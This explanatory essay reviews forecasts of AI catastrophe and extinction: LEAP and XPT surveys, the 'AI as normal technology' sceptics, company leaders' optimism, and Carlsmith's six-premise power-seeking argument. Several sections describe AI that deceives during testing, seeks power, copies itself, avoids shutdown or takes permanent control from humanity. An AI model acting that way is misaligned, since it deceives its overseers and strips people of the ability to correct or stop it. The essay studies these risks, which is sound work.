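Experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2030 about 12 times as likely, and one by 2050 or 2100 about five times as likely. The ratio may be smaller for the later dates partly because the scenarios only describe AI up to 2030. Even if progress is slow until then, AI could still become very powerful by 2060. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of how much danger rapid progress would add, because people who imagine rapid progress may also imagine other changes that make the world more dangerous, such as an arms race that speeds up AI development.

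In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether harm would ever reach an extreme scale. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. If they are right, an event that kills 50 people could be likely even though one that kills hundreds of millions is very unlikely.

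Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. With no assumption about AI progress, the median was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With rapid progress, it was 15% by 2100. The institute calculated how much of this risk each expert attributed to AI, and the median share rose from about 30% under slow progress to 67% under rapid progress. Some experts who attributed a high share to AI thought it was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the threats other than AI were large enough in their own right.

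The experts' forecasts of less deadly harms were also higher under rapid progress. They expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Under rapid progress, they gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

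The institute's summary of this survey gives no superforecaster medians for an AI catastrophe, so it cannot show whether the gap on that question has closed. The 70% forecast of a harmful event cannot show this either, because its threshold is 50 deaths, while a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

### Comparing LEAP with the XPT

The experts in LEAP were less worried about catastrophe than the AI experts in the XPT, even though AI had advanced a great deal between the two studies.

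| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | AI experts, XPT (2022) | Experts, LEAP (2026) | Superforecasters, XPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 2% | 0.73% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2.13% |

LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% even when they assumed rapid progress, while the XPT's AI experts put it at 12% without that assumption. This does not show that experts have become less worried, because the two studies asked different people. The XPT's AI experts were about 30 specialists, in a group with many effective altruists, and they gave their figures after months of debate. LEAP's panel is much larger and includes many economists and policy researchers. Its members typically fill in a survey in under an hour. The forecasts for 2030 are also harder to compare because eight years remained in 2022, but fewer than five in mid-2026.

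Comparing the two groups within each study is safer, because they answered the same question at the same time. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median date for an AI with a long list of advanced abilities was 14 years later than the experts'. In LEAP, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The studies used different definitions and many of the participants were different, but those differences alone probably don't explain the change from a 14-year gap to a three-year gap in the opposite direction. Experts and superforecasters have very probably moved closer together on when powerful AI will arrive.

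A similar comparison for catastrophe requires the superforecasters' answers to the 2026 question, and one for extinction requires a new question, because that survey asked only about catastrophes. Agreement about AGI doesn't show that the groups agree about either risk, since the XPT participants' estimates of extinction risk still differed sixfold when they all assumed AGI.

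## The case for gradual change and very low extinction risk

Each XPT team summarised its members' arguments in writing, and these summaries record why the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.38%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have since become the best-known academic defenders of a related view. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without any technical breakthrough. They don't estimate the chance of extinction.

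Sceptics often believe both that AI will change the world slowly and that even very powerful AI is unlikely to kill everyone, but a person can hold the second belief without the first. In the 2023 follow-up to the XPT, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated 11 people who were worried about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median forecasts were a 90% chance that AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and a 0.12% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by then.

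### Failed predictions and the choice of comparison

Sceptical XPT teams supported their suspicion of hype by citing failed forecasts, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "bold claims on impending AGI". Even a team that worried about self-replicating nanobots acknowledged that Eric Drexler, who had proposed the idea, had since backed away from it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their number has grown.

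These examples mostly concern how soon AI would arrive or what it would do to jobs, so they are little evidence about whether it could kill people. A record of failed extinction predictions would be flawed for a different reason. Nobody would be alive to record a correct one, so the record would contain only failures however dangerous the world was. Such a record is a good reason to give little weight to alarm in itself, but it can't show how dangerous AI is.

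This disagreement reflects different views about which past cases AI resembles. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the world and large mammals died out on most continents. Critics of the sceptics' comparison say that no earlier technology could make plans or help design its successor. A possible objection to the species comparison is that people build and test AI and decide where to use it, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans.

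Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking species by intelligence. They argue for considering power instead, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. Since AI is one of those tools, the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. The two predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

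Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that this missed their point, because human ability also grows with better tools. But their answer holds only while the person adds something to what the AI can do alone. They acknowledge that in chess, a human paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few important tasks are like chess. If many turn out to be, a person assisted by AI will be no more capable at them than the AI alone, and the comparison with earlier tools will be much less reassuring.

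### The difficulty of killing everyone

One XPT team called it "incredibly difficult" to kill all but 5,000 people, the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the outside world. One team compared such people to raccoons and argued that an AI would not bother to exterminate them because they pose little threat. Sceptics also expected resistance, since the armed forces of several nuclear powers could attack an AI while it was still trying to take over mines, chip factories and robot production.

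One reply is that an AI could kill people without hunting them. One team imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without regard for the effect on anything that breathes. An AI might also invent weapons nobody has thought of. Sceptics answered that creating a new pathogen or nanomachine takes many laboratory experiments as well as intelligence, and that someone would then have to manufacture and spread it on a huge scale, perhaps with the unwitting help of the intended victims.

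This is a strong argument that extinction is much less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was about 18% of their median for catastrophe (0.38% against 2.13%), and the AI experts' was 25% (3% against 12%). Dividing one median by another is crude, but the results suggest that both groups expected most catastrophes to leave survivors. They disagreed far more about whether AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

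The chance that people in remote places would survive a disaster can't by itself justify the 0.12% forecast from 2023, because that study also counted it as an existential catastrophe if the population stayed below a million for at least a million years. A sceptic therefore has to believe either that the disaster won't happen or that the survivors would rebuild.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan divides the path from a new AI ability to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage is the slowest. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they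 hired and trained workers.

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

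Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Newer evidence supports gradual change too. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability, which includes giving the same result each time and recognising a failed attempt, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. In November 2026 a speaker told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, How to Think About Technology, 2026).

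In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI really is a normal technology, and accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about danger. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a criminal with a new hacking tool does not have to wait for companies to reorganise. Slow adoption can keep unreliable AI out of hospitals and power stations, but it does not stop an attacker from using AI against them.

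To protect against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human for years. Those tools were free to everyone, but defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems better. For biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. But by their own account, governments have done little so far, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

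### Early harms and reasons to fix them

The optimists on one XPT team thought that regulation and control would develop if AI became a risk, and some LEAP panelists similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules. There are precedents for this. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. The steamboat, meatpacking and aviation industries went through periods when companies competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost.

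Companies also have commercial reasons to fix a system that fails. Waymo, the most cautious of the large self-driving car companies, had the best safety record and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that such an AI would have to do simpler jobs long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be sent back for repair at once.

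Some people who are worried about AI also expect the public and policymakers to respond in ways that reduce the risk. Six of the worried participants in the 2023 debate lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

However, developers can only fix faults they notice. An AI might behave well during testing and pursue other aims once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". Developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards. Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI from human feedback, is less confident. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that better training would help for the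 next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they favour many layers of defence rather than relying on one.

The reaction may also come too late. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. Few regulators have moved that fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples include late reactions. Regulators were slow to act on social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm, and early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before defences improved.

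They reply that restricting AI models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best, so society would need better defences anyway. This is a sensible argument for spending money on defences, but it does not show that they will be ready in time. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, which several XPT teams named as a possible route to catastrophe.

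### A long chain of steps

For AI to cause extinction, several things would have to go wrong. Someone must build a sufficiently capable AI, and it must have aims that conflict with people's. It must gain a great deal of power. It must then have some reason to act in a way that kills everyone, it must have the means, and human defences must fail. If each of these six steps has a 40% chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is

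0.4⁶ ≈ 0.4%

which is close to the superforecasters' median. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reasons from a similar chain, but gives most of the steps higher probabilities.)

The steps are probably not independent. Imagine a one-in-four chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case each step has an 85% chance, and a three-in-four chance that it is fairly easy to control, in which case each has a 25% chance. Each step, taken alone, still has a 40% chance. But the chance of all six is now

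0.25 × 0.85⁶ + 0.75 × 0.25⁶ ≈ 9%

or more than 20 times as high. A single chain can also understate the risk by leaving out other routes to the same end, such as AI making a nuclear war more likely.

Sceptics can answer that long chains may also make the final figure too high. One XPT participant suspected that people drift towards 50% on any step they can't picture clearly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, whatever figure they produced. The sceptics said they would change their minds if AI actually showed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

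Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. This resembles the example above, in which AI is probably easy to control but might be very hard to control. The small chance that it is hard accounts for nearly all the risk, so it matters a great deal to find out whether it is, but nobody yet has measurements as good as the astronomers'.

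### If progress is fast

By late 2026 it was no longer plausible that AI's abilities would improve slowly. In July, Narayanan thought AI was nowhere near the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries. By the end of November, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Narayanan had predicted faster progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, as proofs are. Even so, it is hard to argue that AI lacks creativity when it has solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not.

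Narayanan and Kapoor's case never depended on slow technical progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. They have begun testing whether AI can do open-ended AI research, which could let it speed up its own development. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers it wrote. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

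Other sceptics reject predictions of doom. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan told Claire Lehmann (2026) that such predictions were mistaken, even after several incidents involving rogue AI agents. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes working on AI safety from believing in AI doom. But expectations about the speed of AI progress have shifted a lot. The researcher Ege Erdil took the slower side in a November debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Even so, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI's abilities would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

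Fast progress weakens some of the sceptics' arguments more than others. The history of AI hype becomes a much weaker reason for doubt. Slow adoption remains a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change in a few years, but it offers little protection from an AI still inside its developer's data centre. Reacting to early harms becomes much harder, because people need time between the first warning and the worst outcome, and developers need time to find a fault before they build the next model. The argument that killing everyone is difficult weakens least, since people will still live in remote places however fast AI advances, though a more capable AI might find ways to reach them.

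If capable AI is certain to arrive and the other five of the six steps keep their 40% chances, the risk of extinction rises from 0.4% to 1%. If faster progress also doubles the chance that human defences fail, the risk rises to 2%. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters adjusted their estimates by about this much when they assumed AGI by 2070, though they may have been counting extinction from any cause.

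The sceptics in the 2023 debate thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, but their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The sceptics' low risk forecast for this century therefore depends less on when someone builds powerful AI than on how long people keep power afterwards. AI's recent progress in mathematics and software is only indirect evidence of how long that will be.

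## The case for fast progress with large benefits

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect society to have decades to adapt to AI. The leaders of the largest AI companies are also optimistic, even though they expect AI to surpass people within a few years. They think the most likely result is a much healthier and richer world. Many LEAP panelists agree that AI will do more good than harm, but most of their forecasts are for far slower progress.

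### What company leaders expect

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That period begins once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

One argument for fast progress is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the big discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests that discovery depends on skill rather than luck, and AI could supply skill in bulk. Lockwood, in notes on the essay, finds the argument compelling. But a scientist who makes one big discovery also gets more money and better staff for the next, so repeated success doesn't come from skill alone. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in five to ten years,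 but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are the regular patterns by which models improve as developers use more computing power. In a November 2026 video for investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Disease relics*). The earlier essay was more careful. *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that it made the timing depend on the arrival of powerful AI and set different goals for each of the four diseases. Adding one or two years until powerful AI to five to ten years of compressed progress gives six to twelve years, so "less than a decade" is towards the fast end of Amodei's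 own range.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a similar future in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, as it has since done in mathematics, and thought robots might do useful physical work in 2027. Progress would then become self-reinforcing, as AI sped up AI research, robots built more robots, and automated data centres brought the cost of intelligence down to nearly the cost of electricity. He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never have afforded before.

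### Health, wealth and life satisfaction

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists what benefits they expected if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and if it was rapid. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but they expected a smaller difference between the scenarios.

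Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make much difference in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and most people are poor. Several replied that AI could also reduce poverty. The doubters have a good point about medicine, since effective drugs for all three diseases already exist. The larger fall in deaths therefore depends on AI improving economies and health care as well as medical research.

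The experts' median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress, up from 79 in 2023. These figures are "period" life expectancy, the average length of life if death rates at each age stayed at that year's level. Optimists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways most Americans could afford. Some noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer, so the US could gain years just by catching up. Many others expected the gains to go disproportionately to people with high incomes.

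A ten-year difference between the scenarios is large, but even the rapid forecast is modest by Amodei's standards. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years before 2023. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expects it to rise by 16 years in the 77 years after, which is only about a quarter faster. The comparison slightly understates what AI would have to achieve, because extending the lives of old people is harder than preventing early deaths. Still, the forecast looks much closer to the past rate of medical progress than to a century of progress in a decade.

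Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert expected them to grow by 5% in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance that they would grow by at least 10%. An economy that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double, while one that grows by 5% takes 14.

Some benefits of AI may not show up in growth figures, because people often value a cheap or free service at far more than they pay for it. One way to measure this value is to ask how much people would have to be paid to give the service up. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that US chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to go without AI for a month in 2026. Under rapid progress, both expected this average to reach $1,500 a month by 2030. A few heavy users who would demand enormous sums pull the average up, so a typical user would probably accept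 much less. Panelists with lower forecasts expected the average to fall as more casual users joined.

The panelists didn't expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. When Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and it has barely moved in over a decade. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and none was above 6.1. Panelists observed that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation had hardly changed the average. Some thought the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

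Altman's essay contains another possible explanation, though he does not present it as a problem. If people's expectations rise as quickly as what AI can do for them, they may be much better off but still give their lives the same score. A flat score would therefore be weak evidence that AI had done people no good. A parent whose child survives malaria has gained something important even if the world average score stays at 5.5.

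### Public opinion

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, 69.8% of LEAP's superforecasters and 57.5% of its experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Most experts (73%) and superforecasters (70%) also thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. The public was about evenly split on whether AI would make people better or worse at difficult decisions, while 58% of experts expected an improvement.

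The Pew Research Center had earlier found a much wider gap, with 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expecting a positive effect over 20 years. Another 49% of the public expected equal good and bad effects or weren't sure. Experts answered almost the same way in both surveys, so the difference is mostly in the public samples. People who agree to answer long surveys about AI for LEAP may be more interested in AI and more hopeful about it than most Americans.

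When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48% named curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, but 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to it. In an October survey reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Their overall view of AI scored 42 on an index where 50 is neutral.

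### Expectations inside an AI company

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
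| Average share of their own work AI will be able to do | 75% | 28% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work | over 50% | 5% |
| US economic growth implied by their answers (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The two rows about people's own work cover only US adults who have jobs. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, Park (2026) notes that the researchers left out "don't know" answers, which 12% to 21% of US adults gave, depending on the question. Including them would lower the 39% in the Nobel row to about a third. When the polling company repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure had risen to 44%.

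The researchers calculated the 17.1% growth figure, which would double the economy in about four and a half years, by putting each person's survey answers into Anthropic's own economic model rather than asking for a growth forecast directly. The result for ordinary Americans, 5.4% in 2030, is higher than the 5% that LEAP's median expert expects for advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress. Since the public in LEAP generally expects slower progress than the experts, the more likely explanation is that the model predicts more growth from the same AI abilities than LEAP's experts would. The difference between staff and the public is more informative than either growth figure.

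Beliefs about how much time AI saves account for more of that difference than any other factor in the model. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the US adults said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of how the economy works.

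Anthropic's staff see more of AI than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. This might give staff an early view of what will happen elsewhere, but it might also mislead them. Much of their work is programming, which AI does unusually well, and their company has reorganised itself around AI faster than a hospital or a school could. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company.

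### Expecting good results while fearing catastrophe

Optimism about AI is compatible with serious concern about catastrophe. Under rapid progress, LEAP's median expert forecasts a US life expectancy of 95 in 2100, but also a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by then. Under slow progress, the forecasts are 85 years and 2%. The questions came from consecutive surveys, and the median answers may come from different people, but one person could give both. The life expectancy forecast is a middle estimate, so a 10% chance of disaster hardly affects it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can still expect life to be very good in the other 90% of cases.

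The most likely outcome doesn't determine whether rapid progress would be worth the extra risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of people, or over 800 million, so an extra eight percentage points of risk amounts to at least 64 million deaths on average. If rapid progress also prevented 1.15 million deaths from the three diseases every year from 2050 to 2100, it would save about 58 million lives. Both totals are incomplete, because a catastrophe could kill far more than 10% of people and AI could prevent deaths from many other causes. But they are close enough that a person could accept all of the panel's forecasts and still want AI to advance more slowly.

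Amodei's 2024 essay says that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be, and that the risks are the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to handle the power it is about to receive, but believes that humanity can prevail. Altman's plan likewise starts with solving the alignment problem, making sure that AI systems reliably pursue what people really want over the long term. Altman's essay doesn't explain how to do this, or what companies should do if they can't. For anyone who doubts that companies will solve the problem in time, the promised benefits are a reason to be careful.

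### Commercial interest

Company leaders profit when people believe in AI's promise. Amodei made the "relics of the past" forecast while selling shares in Anthropic, which *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a $1 trillion public company.

Amodei anticipated this suspicion. He wrote in his 2024 essay that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists. Although a company interested only in sales would be unlikely to warn so often that its product might be disastrous, warnings can also have commercial value because they suggest that the product is powerful and the company responsible. In the video, Amodei said that the company that "gets the risks right" would be the one society trusts to deliver the benefits. Reece calls this the most compelling case for Anthropic's approach, but suspects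 that too much gloom will make people distrust every AI company.

Leaders of AI companies have a motive to exaggerate, but people with much less to gain also expect good results. Superforecasters generally don't work for AI companies, and a larger share of them than of LEAP's experts expect AI to benefit the United States. Their forecasts support the leaders' optimism about AI's benefits, but not about its speed. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts in 2025 fell far short of the leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The leaders could still be right, and their companies see new models before anyone else does, but their motive to exaggerate is a reason to judge them by how their earlier predictions turned out.

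### Who would benefit

LEAP's experts expected poorer countries to gain less growth from AI than rich ones. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expected them to grow by close to 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, about the same as in the 2000s. They would still grow faster than advanced economies, but their lead would shrink from more than two percentage points to about one, so they would catch up more slowly. Some panelists feared that AI would stop workers from moving out of low-productivity jobs into better ones, the usual route out of poverty, and that robots would let manufacturers return to rich countries.

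Amodei agrees that faster growth in developing countries won't reduce inequality by itself and that sharing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Cheap access would help a farmer who needs advice or a clinic without a specialist. It would do less for someone whose job has disappeared, since an employer can buy the same AI. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has cut the junior share of its technical hires from 27% to 9%.

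Altman answers that people found new work after the industrial revolution and will do so again, partly because they care about other people in a way they don't care about machines. That may be right, but it leaves open who will support people until they find that work. A richer country can afford to compensate people who lose their jobs, but its government still has to choose to, and people in poor countries would depend on governments they can't vote for.

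## The case for a substantial risk of catastrophe

Many of the people most worried about AI expect companies to build systems that outperform humans before anyone knows how to control what those systems aim for. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith turns this worry into an argument with six premises and puts a probability on each. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on such risks.

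### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems, here called "strategic agents", that have three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they could do with more power.

An agent can usually pursue its goal better with more money, more computing power and less interference, whatever that goal is. An agent with the wrong goal could therefore try to gain power over people without hating them. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

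The premises cover the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. Strategic agents become possible and affordable to build: 65%. This is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research by colleagues.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%. Planning helps with many of the jobs that people want AI to do. The other 20% is mostly for a future in which collections of specialised tools do those jobs instead.
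3. Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%. Developers can measure how an AI behaves, but they don't directly control or understand its goals. On the other hand, testing should reveal many faults, and training an AI hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way.
4. Some agents seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. If faulty agents are tempting, the least careful companies or countries will probably use them, and others will feel pressure to follow. But Carlsmith also expects smaller failures to give people some warning.
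5. The agents gain so much power that nearly all of humanity permanently loses control: 40%. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, so much worse would still have to happen. But a world that had let things go that far would already be in trouble.
6. This loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95%. It might not be one if the AI systems went on to create a good future.

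Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen from 5% to above 10%, though the updated report gives no new figures for the separate premises. At the time of the original estimate, his low and high guesses for the premises produced totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

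### Where superforecasters disagree

Good Judgment later recruited superforecasters to review the report, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and gave final forecasts in May 2023. Each running total in the table is the product of that group's figures from the top row down to that point.

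| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith, running total | Superforecasters, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic agents are feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Humanity loses control | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
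| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. On their figures, there is a 42% chance that people will be able and eager to build strategic agents and that safe ones will be much harder to build, twice the chance on Carlsmith's figures. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was only slightly less likely than Carlsmith did. The two sides disagreed most about whether people could still stop dangerous AI after it had done that much damage. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control, and the superforecasters gave 5%.

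They also disagree about whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant. Without this question, the gap between their estimates falls from about 25-fold to tenfold.

AI progress since 2021 does little to settle the dispute. Companies now build and sell AI agents, so the incentive to do so is no longer in much doubt. But even if strategic agents and the incentives to build them were both certain, Carlsmith's original figures would give a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' would give 0.3%.

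The superforecasters' median for all six premises being true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for each premise. These figures can differ without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Ann gives two premises 5% and 90%, Ben gives them 90% and 5%, and Cat gives both 5%. The median for each premise is 5%, and multiplying the medians gives 0.25%. But multiplying each person's own probabilities gives 4.5% for Ann, 4.5% for Ben and 0.25% for Cat, so the median is 4.5%. On a separate question with a later deadline, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

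*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to how Carlsmith divides up the problem. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could instead list what must go right for humanity to become safe. Suppose developers must find a way to control AI, their rivals must adopt it, and governments must keep everyone using it. If each has an 80% chance, humanity becomes safe only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and others that described success instead of failure. All still implied a risk of about 5%, but this was a weak test because Carlsmith admitted to being used to the original six premises by then.

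Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive, their record on long-term questions was less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried. But he accepted that their lower forecasts had to reduce his confidence in the argument if higher ones would have increased it.

### Training, competition and speed

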